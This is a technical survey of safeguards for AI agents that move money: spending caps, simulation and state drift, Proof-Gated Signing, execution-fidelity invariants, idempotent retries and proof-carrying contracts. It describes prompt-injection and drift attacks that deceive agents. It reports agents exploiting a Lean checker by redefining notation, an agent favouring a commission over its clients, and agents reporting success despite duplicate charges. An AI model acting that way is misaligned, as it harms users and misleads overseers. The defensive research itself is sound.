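*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes spending limits set in the wallet, in the contract that the agent calls, and through token approvals. A wallet can apply rules that take more into account, such as the total spent so far. Some providers enforce limits outside the blockchain. According to Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, a contract enforces the company's spend permissions, while its policies run on its own protected hardware. The policies can cover any type of transaction, but the wallet's owner has to trust Coinbase to apply them.

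### Computing the worst loss

If the limits work, the owner can calculate the most that a deceived agent could lose. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* lists the terms of a permission, which include a spender, a token, an allowance, the length of a period, and start and end times. The allowance resets every period, so the worst loss is

allowance × (end − start) ÷ period, with the number of periods rounded up.

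If an agent may spend up to 10 USDC a week for 30 days, the user can lose at most 50 USDC, because the last two days fall in a fifth week with its own full allowance. The agent can also spend 20 USDC within two minutes, 10 at the end of one week and 10 at the start of the next. In MetaMask's version, unused allowance does not carry over to the next period. MetaMask's *Use native token permissions* describes a simpler permission with a total that never resets, such as 0.05 ETH.

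The owner can revoke a permission, so the loss also depends on how soon somebody notices. Ripple gives an example with nested caps of 10 ETH per transaction, 50 ETH in any 24 hours, and 500 ETH in total. A thief would need at least five transactions to take 50 ETH, and an owner who stopped the thief after two and a half days would have lost at most 150 ETH. With only the cap on each transaction, the thief could repeat the transaction until the wallet was empty.

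### Losses that caps allow

A cap limits what an agent can send from the wallet but doesn't check what the wallet receives in return. This works well for an agent that buys cheap online services, but not for one that trades. If an owner lets an agent sell $50,000 of ether a day, the agent could sell it for nothing and lose the full $50,000, whereas an honest sale with a 0.3% fee would cost about $150. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the economic value of this infrastructure comes from widening the range of actions that people can safely delegate, but a cap makes trading safe only in amounts that the owner can afford to lose entirely.

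A list of allowed contracts doesn't solve this problem. An exchange on the list might have an administrator who can replace its code, and even an exchange that works as intended will fill an order at a terrible price if the agent doesn't set a minimum amount to receive.

MetaMask offers a condition that accounts for incoming money by requiring a balance to rise by at least a set amount, or to fall by no more than a set amount. The wallet checks this post-condition before the result becomes final. But the owner has to choose the amount in advance. A minimum of 2,400 USDC might suit the sale of 1 ETH today but be wrong tomorrow, or for the sale of 0.5 ETH. Somebody has to calculate a new amount for each transaction, and it can't be the agent, because an attacker may have deceived it.

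### When the state changes after the check

Many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it. The wallet runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and shows what would change. A guard program could do the same for an agent and refuse any transaction with a bad result. But the state may change before the real transaction runs, which is called state drift. *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* (Persson, 2024), a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, lists state drift among the reasons a simulation can be wrong, along with randomness and contracts that behave differently when simulated.

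Attackers can cause drift deliberately. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered its victim a small payment of ether, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount arriving. The attackers then changed the contract's state, and the victim signed about 30 seconds later. The transaction drained the wallet of 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000. Scam Sniffer recommends refreshing simulations more often, which would have helped here but would not help if attackers changed the state after the victim signed, while the transaction was waiting to enter a block.

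### Proof-Gated Signing

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) combines a simulation, a proof and a set of post-conditions to deal with state drift. A guard program holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The guard handles each proposal in five steps.

1. It runs the proposed calls on a copy of the blockchain and records their effects on the wallet's balances, on approvals to spend its tokens, on payments, and on the ownership of any contracts the wallet owns.
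2. It refuses the proposal if the simulation reverts or breaks one of four structural rules.
3. It sets a band around each asset's current price and asks an SMT solver whether any prices in the band would put the loss above the owner's limit. If so, it refuses and gives the agent those prices as the reason.
4. It derives post-conditions from the simulated effects. No balance may fall by more than it did in the simulation, and each incoming amount must reach at least 99% of its simulated value. The solver then has to prove that every outcome meeting these conditions stays within the limit, at every price in the band.
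5. It signs a call to the wallet's `executeChecked` function, which runs the agent's calls and then tests the post-conditions. If any of them fails, the whole transaction reverts.

The structural rules don't depend on prices. An ordinary account may receive money only if it belongs to a payee on the owner's list, and only up to that payee's cap. No untrusted contract may keep an approval to spend the wallet's tokens. The wallet must remain the owner of its contracts, and tokens without a known price may not enter or leave the wallet.

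### The limit on losses

The limit compares what a transaction loses with what it trades. For each asset a that the guard tracks, Δₐ is the change in the wallet's balance, pₐ is the price, and πₐ is the amount credited as a payment to listed payees. The guard calculates

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

L is the unexplained loss, meaning the value that left the wallet and neither came back in another form nor went to a listed payee. V is the total value that left, apart from payments to listed payees. The transaction has to satisfy

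L ≤ sV + f

where s is the share of V that may go to trading costs, and f is a fixed sum that keeps small transactions from failing over small costs. In Ghosh's experiments, s is 3% and f is $25.

If the agent pays 1,000 USDC to a listed payee, L and V are both zero and the transaction passes. If it sends 1,000 USDC to a contract that returns nothing, L and V are both about $1,000. The limit is $55, so the transaction does not pass. But if the agent sends the same contract $20, the limit is $25.60 and the transaction passes. The formula therefore lets a deceived agent give away about $25 per transaction.

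A session budget limits how often this can happen. Each transaction must also satisfy

W_spent + L ≤ W_max

where W_spent is the loss so far in the session and W_max is the budget, which Ghosh set at $5,000.

### A worked example: selling one WETH

An agent proposes to sell 1 WETH, priced at $2,500, and the simulation returns 2,450 USDC. At the current prices, the loss is $50. Ghosh's price band is 0.5% in each direction, so WETH could be worth up to $2,512.50 and USDC as little as $0.995. The 1% tolerance allows the inflow to drop to 2,425.50 USDC. The worst case combines all three:

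L = 2,512.50 − 2,425.50 × 0.995 = $99.13

The limit at those prices is $25 plus 3% of $2,512.50, or $100.38, so the guard signs the transaction. The table shows what happens when the simulation returns less.

| Simulated inflow | Tolerance | Lowest allowed inflow | Worst loss | Within $100.38? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,450 USDC | 1% | 2,425.50 USDC | $99.13 | yes |
| 2,440 USDC | 1% | 2,415.60 USDC | $108.98 | no |
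| 2,440 USDC | 0 | 2,440 USDC | $84.70 | yes |
| 2,420 USDC | 0 | 2,420 USDC | $104.60 | no |

At 2,440 USDC, the proof fails with the 1% tolerance, so the guard tries again with no tolerance. The proof now succeeds and the guard signs, but the transaction will revert if the trade returns even slightly less than in the simulation. At 2,420 USDC, the guard refuses to sign. The loss at current prices would be only $80, below the $100 limit, but the guard allows for those prices being wrong.

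The budget also applies to the worst case. If the session had already lost $4,950, the guard would block even the sale for 2,450 USDC, because that sale could lose up to $74.75 with no tolerance.

Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need an SMT solver. The worst case always lies at the extremes of the price band and the allowed outcomes, so a short program could check it directly. A solver would be more useful for policies with linked prices or limits across several assets.

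### What the theorem guarantees

Let c be the list of lowest allowed balance changes, which in the first row of the table is −1 WETH and +2,425.50 USDC, with no decrease in anything else. Suppose the solver has proved that, for all prices p in the band and all outcomes Δ ≥ c,

L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W_spent + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max.

Ghosh's theorem states that if `executeChecked` then finishes without reverting, the actual outcome meets the owner's limits at every price in the band. Every credited payee has received at least the credited amount, every approval the guard capped is within its cap, and the wallet still owns its contracts. This holds no matter how the blockchain's state changed after the simulation.

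The proof relies on transactions being atomic. The wallet runs the calls and tests the results in the same transaction, so nobody can act in between. If the transaction completes, its outcome met the post-conditions, and the solver has already shown that every such outcome stays within the limits. Drift can therefore make a transaction fail, but it can't make a completed one exceed the limits. An attacker can still use drift to make the agent's transactions revert repeatedly, which wastes gas and may stop the agent from finishing its task.

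The theorem has five trusted parts:

- The guard's code works, and only the guard can use the signing key.
- The wallet carries out `executeChecked` correctly.
- The tracked tokens report their balances truthfully.
- The true prices lie within the band.
- The policy reflects what the owner wants.

The theorem doesn't cover NFTs (tokens for unique items) or signed messages that approve spending without a transaction, because such messages never pass through `executeChecked`. An agent that could reach the key by another route could bypass the guard. Ghosh suggests an ERC-4337 validation rule that makes the account reject anything that has not gone through the guard.

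### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a local blockchain with five honest exchange pools, several malicious contracts, and a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The tests covered 14 families of attack and 12 of honest activity, each with 10 variants that used different amounts. An attack counted as harmful if, without any defense, more than $1 reached the attacker or was destroyed, or if the wallet lost ownership of its vault. This definition doesn't refer to the policy, so the guard can't score well just by enforcing its own rules.

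| Defense | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

Fifty of the attacks used state drift. The simulation-only guard missed all 50, and the list missed 40. Under Proof-Gated Signing, none of them earned the attacker anything. In 40 cases, the post-conditions failed and the transaction reverted. These included attacks in which a pool's owner replaced the pool's code after the check, or a token's owner raised its transfer fee to as much as 90%.

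In the other 10 drift cases, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and tried to trade ahead of it without violating them. The same attacker had made $13,300 to $32,300 per scenario against an unguarded wallet. With a 1% tolerance and a 0.3% pool fee on each of the attacker's two trades, no attack was profitable, and the agent's transactions went through normally. Ghosh notes that this result depends on the pool's depth, the trade sizes and the tolerance. Under other conditions, an attacker might take up to about 1% of the incoming amount, or 24.50 USDC in the WETH example.

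A swap's ordinary minimum output would have stopped some of these attacks, but in Ghosh's scenarios the deceived agent had set it to zero. A minimum also protects only one token in one trade, so it would not have stopped the attacks in which the agent made a legitimate swap and added a small transfer to the attacker in the same transaction.

The guard refused three honest transactions, all swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 in a small pool. Their losses were 2.2% to 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but exceeded it at the worst prices in the band. The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas per transaction, or roughly $1 when a unit of gas costs 10 billionths of an ether and ether costs $2,500. The guard's decision typically took less than a fifth of a second.

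Ghosh designed both the defense and the attacks, and warns that the 93.6% is not an estimate of real-world effectiveness. The 140 scenarios are also less varied than they may seem, because in 13 of the 14 attack families all 10 variants were prevented. Adding a second family with the same results as the one that mostly succeeded would have lowered the rate to 132 of 150, or 88%. A rerun reproduced every result, but this shows only that the software behaves consistently. The contracts were simplified, the reference prices never moved, and nobody measured how often real transactions drift. The theorem does not depend on these choices, so it is stronger evidence about drift than the percentages.

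### Slow drains within the policy

All nine failures came from the same family. In each, the agent used a malicious pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price and kept the rest. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps and lost about 1.8% on each, which the policy allows as an ordinary trading cost. Without a guard, the attacker gained $5,700 to $10,800. With the guard, the budget stopped the swaps after the attacker had gained $4,530 to $4,760. In the tenth variant, the guard blocked the first swap because the loss was too large.

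Like the periodic caps described earlier, the budget resets with each session, so an attacker who could deceive the agent every day for a week might take up to $35,000. It is still much better for a trading agent than a cap on total spending, because it limits how much the agent can lose rather than how much it can trade.

A smaller budget would reduce these drains, but it would also stop honest transactions sooner, because ordinary fees count toward it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each. The budget ran out in three of them, after 23 to 31 transactions, and 9 of the 200 transactions failed as a result. Ghosh suggests making the budget depend on trading volume or on the expected cost of each trade. An attacker could then take more by making the agent trade more, unless the owner also limited the volume.

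### A flaw in how the guard counted payments

An independent audit of the guard's first draft found that it credited the amount an agent intended to pay, not the amount the payee received. The two amounts differ when a token charges a fee on every transfer. If the agent sent a listed payee $1,000 of a token whose owner takes half as a fee, the draft would have credited the full $1,000 and calculated an unexplained loss of zero, even though $500 went to the token's owner.

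Ghosh changed the guard to credit the smaller of the intended amount and the amount that arrived in the simulation. The wallet also checks the payee's balance when the real transaction runs. To test this check, Ghosh added 10 attacks in which the token's owner sets the fee to zero before the simulation and raises it to between 30% and 90% afterwards. The wallet sends exactly the expected amount, so checking its own balance would not reveal the attack. The check on the payee's balance stopped all 10, and all 10 succeeded when Ghosh removed it.

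The proof could not have revealed this mistake because the solver analyzes L, and the error was in how the guard calculated π, an input to L.

### Language models as reviewers

A second language model could review the agent's proposed calls. Ghosh tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model read the user's task and the calls, then decided whether to allow them. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% on the same scenarios.

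Ghosh then gave the model the simulation results too. Its overall prevention rate stayed at 58.3%, but its decisions changed. It caught all five attacks that used a fake pool, up from one, because the simulation showed the pool paying out almost nothing. But it caught none of the five attacks in which a pool's owner replaces the code after the check, down from three. The simulation ran before the replacement, so its results looked normal. Five cases are too few to measure the size of this effect, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to human reviewers too.

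The model also detected a risk that the guard does not check for. Without the simulation, it flagged all five large swaps with a minimum output of zero before anyone had attacked them. It also rejected all five honest swaps with the same setting. The guard allowed those honest swaps because it had added its own minimum.

Ghosh also ran 20 short tests in which two Claude models operated the wallet. Some tests hid malicious instructions in what the models read. The models ignored or declined most of these instructions, but they knew they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful. Both models proposed depositing ether into a fake bridge, a contract that claimed to move it to another blockchain but sent it to the attacker. The guard refused the deposit because nothing came back to the wallet. It would also refuse a deposit into a real bridge, because the money arrives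 on a different blockchain. An owner who wants the agent to use a bridge has to add it to a list of exceptions, and protection against fake bridges then depends on that list being right.

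## Can software guarantee that what was shown to the user is what happens?

Ghosh's guard limits how much a transaction can lose, but a transaction within the limit may still differ from the one the user approved, and an agent may send it twice. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) proposes a guarantee against both problems, called execution fidelity. A session is one request and everything the agent does to carry it out. Each session must either have no effect on the blockchain or execute, only once, exactly the transaction that the software showed the user. Yin's company, Datumpont AI, runs the wallet system that the paper describes and tests.

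### Four coordinates and an amount

To compare what the user saw with what happened, software has to describe both in the same terms. Yin uses an amount and four coordinates, called wallet, chain, address and protocol. The wallet is the secret phrase from which the software derives the user's keys. The chain is the blockchain, and the address is an account on it. The protocol is the form in which the account holds the money, such as a token or a balance at an exchange.

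Suppose a user asks an agent to "deposit all my USDC to Hyperliquid", an exchange with its own blockchain. The agent turns the request into this change:

| | Wallet | Chain | Address | Protocol | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | user's phrase | Arbitrum | user's Arbitrum address | USDC | 54.33 |
| After | same phrase | Hyperliquid | user's Hyperliquid address | USDC in a trading account | 54.33 |

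None of the eight transaction types in Yin's scheme changes the wallet. Yin still includes the wallet because people often have several, and choosing the wrong one was the second most common failure in the live system. With the wallet listed, the software can tell users they chose the wrong one instead of just reporting that the balance is too low.

Some requests don't specify a single transaction. A user who says "move my stables somewhere safer" may hold three kinds of dollar token on several chains. "Safer" might mean a chain where transactions become final sooner, or a place where the user keeps control of the keys. Each reading leads to a different transaction with its own costs and risks, so the software has no single transaction to show and should ask the user what they meant. Yin points out that benchmarks for agents often count a plausible guess as success and a question as failure.

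### Six faults

Yin allows for six things that can go wrong in a session:

- The agent misunderstands the request and chooses the wrong transaction.
- The blockchain's state changes between planning and sending.
- Nobody can tell for some time whether a transaction took effect, or a server gives the wrong answer.
- The agent repeats a call, for instance after an error.
- The network delivers the same request more than once.
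- A program acting for the user makes the call, instead of the user.

No software can rule out the first fault, so the guarantee does not cover whether the transaction shown is the one the user wanted. The other five faults may prevent a transaction, but they must never cause one that the user didn't see. If T is the transaction shown and R is the collection of transactions that took effect, counting repeats, then fidelity requires

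R = { } or R = {T}.

### Seven invariants from three kinds of failure

R can break this condition by containing a transaction the user never saw, an altered version of T, or a second copy of T. Yin derives seven invariants from what the software must check to rule out each case.

| Failure | Invariant | What the software checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something never shown runs | Confirmation | Someone has confirmed this exact transaction | Before deriving the key |
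| | Scoped delegation | The caller has permission for this type of action | Before the wallet handles the call |
| Something altered runs | Sufficient balance | The balance on the blockchain covers the amount | Before the preview, and again before signing |
| Something runs twice | Observable outcome | The transaction has appeared on the blockchain; if not, the wallet reports "uncertain" | For up to 12 seconds after sending |
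| | No false success | The transaction's identifier exists on the blockchain | Before reporting success |
| | Safe retry | The first attempt has had no effect | Before the agent repeats a step |
| | Duplicate requests | The same sender has not sent identical data in the last 30 seconds | When a request arrives |

Every transaction must be signed with a key, so withholding the key until someone confirms stops any transaction the user hasn't seen. The permission check is separate because a confirmation doesn't show that the caller was entitled to confirm.

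The balance check prevents the wallet from swapping less than the user approved. If a user approves a swap of 200 USDT (another dollar token) but has only 150, software designed to be helpful might swap the 150 instead. The user never approved that transaction, so the wallet has to refuse. It must also read the balance from the blockchain, because a stored copy may be out of date.

Duplicates need four invariants because they have several causes. A wallet may wrongly report a failure, so the agent tries again. The agent may also repeat a call even when no failure was reported, or the network may repeat the original request. In May 2026, Yin's system had begun to process a request from an outside service when a server between them returned an error. The service sent the same data again eight seconds later. The system now recognizes such copies and returns its earlier response without acting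 again.

### Why an unclear outcome is not a failure

On April 30, 2026, one of the system's agents was making its daily 200 USDT purchase of bitcoin. The wallet reported that the swap had failed, so the agent tried again. Both swaps went through, three minutes apart, and the user spent 400 USDT. Yin calls this a phantom failure, in which a valid transaction goes through after the wallet has stopped checking for it.

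Under the invariants, the wallet would report the outcome as uncertain and give the user a link to look up the transaction. The agent would then have to check the blockchain before trying again. Yin added this retry check within the week. It would have prevented the second swap if the first was already visible on the blockchain.

But the first swap might still be waiting to enter a block. The agent would find all 200 USDT in the account, conclude that the swap had failed, and send another. Both could then execute. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't prevent this. Suppose the network loses a request in one case and only delays it in another. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task when a request is lost must eventually send the request again. If the delay is long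 enough, the agent will also resend a request that was only delayed, creating a duplicate.

Yin's proof therefore works only if "no effect" means that the first transaction can no longer happen, and a balance can't show that. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) considers a retry justified if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat won't have a second effect. Services often provide this guarantee through an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts at most once on each label.

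Ethereum has a similar safeguard. Each transaction carries a number called a nonce, and an account can execute only one transaction with a given nonce, according to *Ethereum accounts* in the Ethereum documentation. If an agent retries a swap with the original nonce, at most one of the two transactions can run. If it uses the next nonce instead, the network may execute both. Yin's retry invariant doesn't require the agent to reuse the nonce, but adding that requirement would prevent a retry from causing a second swap on Ethereum.

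Li, who works at Microsoft, measured how often agents create duplicate actions in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and similar services. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. The delay was 90 seconds, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate, mostly because the records they checked were also slow to update.

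Li then let every service accept idempotency keys. Duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a delayed request created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

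Liu and colleagues found another reason not to let the model choose the key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 tests when the prompt showed no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also showed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models did not make this mistake. Ordinary software can avoid the problem by assigning one key to each intended action and using it for every attempt, as Li recommends.

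### How much the safeguards helped

Yin reports 108 live operations on eight blockchains, including transfers, swaps and exchange trades. These show that the system works with real money and that the failures it guards against do occur, but not how much the invariants helped, because there was no comparison without them. Yin withholds the transaction identifiers to protect the privacy of the wallets' owner, so outsiders can't check the record.

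The live record suggests that caution reduces how many purchases the agent completes on its own. Of 87 scheduled purchases, only 28 succeeded without the owner's help. The agent referred another 28 to the owner, 21 ended in errors, and 10 stopped for safety. None produced a duplicate (the 400 USDT incident came before the retry check).

For a controlled comparison, Yin wrote 60 requests designed to trigger the known failures and ran them with and without the safeguards.

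| Model | Passed with safeguards | Passed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |

The first two models gained about 74 points on average. Gemini gained little because, even without any safeguards, it declined to start a transaction in 46 of the 60 cases. A fourth model, GPT-5 nano, ran out of time so often that Yin could collect only 19 to 22 results for it with the safeguards.

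A developer who tested the safeguards only on Gemini might have abandoned them as useless, even though the results on Claude showed an enormous improvement. Yin concludes that testing a safety system on a single model can produce almost any result, and that researchers should deliberately vary the model. The small gain on Gemini doesn't show that a cautious model can do without the safeguards, because the test without them recorded only the model's first response. It never reached the point where the agent has to decide whether to retry a transaction with an unclear outcome.

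The scoring also makes the 74-point gain hard to interpret. When a request was not supposed to end in a completed transaction, any refusal, question or preview counted as a pass. The wallet returns a preview whenever nobody has confirmed, so the confirmation step alone could account for much of the gain. Turning off the balance check or the rule against false success changed the pass rate by less than 4 points on all three models in the table.

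Yin tested the other five invariants with small programs written alongside the safeguards. The programs passed all 20 cases with each check on, and between 0 and 8 with it off. The tests show that each check works on the failure it was written for, but not how often that failure would occur in practice.

Li's experiments show that a better model can replace some safeguards but not others. When an immediate check could resolve a failure, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that the analysis could explain. When requests were delayed or the network delivered them twice, differences between models accounted for 8%, while the service's rules, such as whether it accepted keys, accounted for 81%.

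### The word "false"

Yin's theorem assumes that the wallet's code carries out the checks correctly, and for a time the live system's code did not. Each call from the agent includes a field indicating whether the user has confirmed it. Some programs sent "false" as text instead of as a true-or-false value. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the wallet accepted unconfirmed calls as confirmed. Yin corrected every tool that can move money so that it interprets the text explicitly.

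The confirming call must also carry the same transaction as the preview, a requirement that a programmer could easily miss. Yin's published pseudocode recomputes the transaction on the second call but does not compare it with the first. A real wallet without that comparison could show the user one transaction and sign another.

### Where the guarantee stops

The first of the three limits Yin describes arises when an agent acts with no one present and a permission check replaces human confirmation. The check resembles a session key, but it limits only the types of action the agent may take, not the amounts. If the user wants to send one unit and the agent prepares a transfer of ten, the wallet will allow it. Execution fidelity still holds, because the software previewed a ten-unit transfer and carried out that transfer once. Yin suggests adding spending caps and lists of allowed recipients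 to the permissions.

A wallet can guarantee that it carries out what it showed, but the user may not have read all of it. Yin says a person can compare the four coordinates and the amount with their request in a fraction of a second. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When approving a request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few checked which blockchain it was for. In a second study, with 30 people, 40% said they would sign a simulated phishing request, almost the same as the 43% who would sign an ordinary spending approval.

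The second limit is the 30-second window for recognizing duplicate requests. If a copy arrives after 40 seconds, the system treats it as a new session. The theorem covers each session separately, so both transactions can go through without violating it. A longer window would catch more copies, but it could also block a user who wants to make the same payment twice.

The third limit is that a plan with several steps can stop partway. Suppose an agent has to swap a token and then move the proceeds to another blockchain. If it stops after the swap, the swap has matched its preview and run once, but the user is left with a token they didn't want on a chain they meant to leave. On a single blockchain, a contract can often combine the steps into one atomic transaction. But a transaction on one blockchain can't undo a completed transaction on another, so a plan that spans two chains needs some other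 way to recover.

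## Can an agent be made to prove that each action keeps an agreement?

The guard in Proof-Gated Signing has to find its own proof that a transaction is safe. In proof-carrying code, an older method that Necula introduced in 1997, the sender of a program has to supply a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. What the sender has to prove depends on the program and the recipient's safety rules, so the sender can't choose something easier to prove.

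The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check. Checking a proof is also much less work than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku takes far less time than solving one. A small, simple checker is enough, even if the sender needed a powerful program to find the proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues apply this division of work to AI agents. In their system, Proof-Carrying Contracts, an agent must supply a proof with every action it takes through a tool. The agent may be the user's own assistant, which a malicious email might deceive, or it may belong to another company with its own interests.

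### What the travel contract contains

The family in the paper's travel example wants three nights in hotels and a visa. Its contract with the travel agency has four main parts:

- **Clauses** are conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. The passport may go only to the consulate, and every booked hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
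- **The goal** is a confirmed hotel for each night and a granted visa.
- **Tools** are the only actions the agent can take. It can rate a hotel, book one, download mail, send the passport, and claim payment.
- **Tool models** describe every state that might arise during a call. The model of a booking has to allow for the hotel accepting, refusing or not answering, and for changes the agent didn't cause, such as new mail arriving.

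A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget. It also runs the agent in a sandbox, where the agent can affect things outside only through the tools. Before signing, both parties can verify which software the Airlock is running, so they don't need to trust whoever hosts it.

### From a request to an action

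Each action goes through four steps.

1. The Airlock reads the current state and shows the agent part of it. The passport's contents stay hidden.
2. The agent chooses a tool call and supplies a proof written in Lean. It may get the proof from another program.
3. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof has to establish, called the obligation. It derives this from the clauses, the tool's model and what the agent has seen.
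4. A proof checker tests the proof against the obligation. If the proof passes, the Airlock makes the call. If not, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, made in state s, may pass through state s′. For every state s that satisfies the clauses and matches what the agent has seen, the agent has to prove that

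there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′), and C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

Because the condition applies to every s′, the clauses hold whatever the tool might do, including partway through the call. Requiring at least one s′ blocks calls that the model doesn't cover. Without that requirement, the agent could "prove" such a call safe because there would be no states to check.

The state may change while the agent writes its proof, so the full obligation also allows for a limited number of steps that the Airlock takes by itself in the meantime. If the Airlock takes more steps than that before the proof arrives, the agent has to start again from newer information.

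The Airlock generates the proof obligation itself because an agent that wrote its own could prove something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues point to a Lean submission system that AI agents exploited by changing what the notation in a statement meant.

### Staying within 2,000 euros

For a booking, the budget part of the obligation comes down to one inequality. If b is the total already committed and q is the most the new booking may cost, the agent has to prove that

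b + q ≤ 2,000.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to a hotel. It can prove that another booking of up to 1,000 euros is within budget, because the total would be at most 1,900. A booking of up to 1,200 euros could bring the total to 2,100. That makes the inequality false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock won't make the booking.

The Airlock records each commitment before it sends the payment instruction, because the payment service might charge the account before it replies. The Airlock never lowers a recorded amount, so if the 900-euro booking ends up costing 850 euros, the other 50 euros stay unavailable and the agent may be unable to spend the whole budget.

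### A partner hotel and a request for the passport

In the paper's example session, an agent puts a commission ahead of the family's interests. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency the commission, for 260 euros. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for up to 900 euros.

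Later, the agent receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to obey. The contract approves only the consulate as a recipient, so this call also fails.

The Airlock has no information about the commission and doesn't detect that the email is a prompt injection. It would reject the same calls from an honest agent that had made a mistake.

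### Payment and refund

The agent also needs a proof to collect the fee. The model of the payment tool allows no states unless the contract's goal has been reached, so the agent can satisfy the "at least one s′" requirement only by proving that the goal has been reached. In the example, the agent claims the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the claim. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the hotels have confirmed all three nights, the agent can prove this. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the fee.

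If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock uses a control routine, which runs between the agent's calls, to end the contract and refund the fee.

Some contracts need this routine to act before a limit is reached. Suppose a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs that cost up to 10 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop. The clauses then have to keep 50 euros of the budget in reserve, or the jobs could exceed the budget before they stop.

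### The main theorem and its seven assumptions

The main theorem is that, under seven assumptions, the protection the parties specified holds in the real world from the contract's start until it closes. The Airlock pays the fee only if the goal had been reached by the time payment began, and it ends the contract early only if it has found one of the agreed reasons. If there is a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. These guarantees hold for any agent, including a malicious one, and for any sequence of requests and proofs.

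| Assumption | What has to be true | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Code |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that can happen during a call | Code and the world |
| Initialization and control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock's own steps keep it in one | Code |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock makes only the call that the proof was about, once, and within the allowed time | Code |
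| Fidelity | The Airlock's records correctly describe the world | The world |
| Adequacy | If the records satisfy the clauses, the protection holds in the world, and likewise for the goal | Wording of the clauses |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | Code and access rights |

The assumptions about the world can fail. The budget clause limits what the Airlock has recorded, but the family cares about what the payment service charges. The two match only if the service never charges more than the limit in each instruction. If the service allows charges to exceed that limit by 5%, the Airlock has to record the extra 5% as well. An assumption also fails if a hotel sends a genuine confirmation and then cancels the room.

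Whether a goal is adequate depends on what each record means. A record that a hotel confirmed a room remains true after the hotel cancels, so a goal that requires only recorded confirmations doesn't guarantee that the family has a room. The goal could instead require unexpired confirmations from hotels that have committed to hold the room until the confirmation expires. The parties also have to decide whether the specified protection is the one they want, because a proof can't settle that.

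Without isolation, an agent that had its own copy of the payment credentials could bypass the Airlock. Adding that possibility to the tool models wouldn't help, because if the agent could overspend during any call, it could never prove that a call was safe, and the Airlock would have to refuse every call.

None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can replace the agent without rechecking every assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list what they haven't proved and name someone to answer for each item. The payment service, for example, might accept responsibility for respecting its limits. That would settle who pays if the service overcharges, but it wouldn't prevent the overcharge.

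### Why the job may never get done

The theorem covers safety, apart from the deadline, and doesn't guarantee that the family gets a trip. An Airlock that refused every call until the deadline and then returned the fee would satisfy it. The hotels may be full, or the consulate may refuse the visa. The agent may also fail to prove something true, since no general procedure can settle every possible obligation, or it may find the proof too late to use it.

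Even the deadline guarantees only that payment or termination begins in time. If the payment service fails partway through, the transfer may not arrive.

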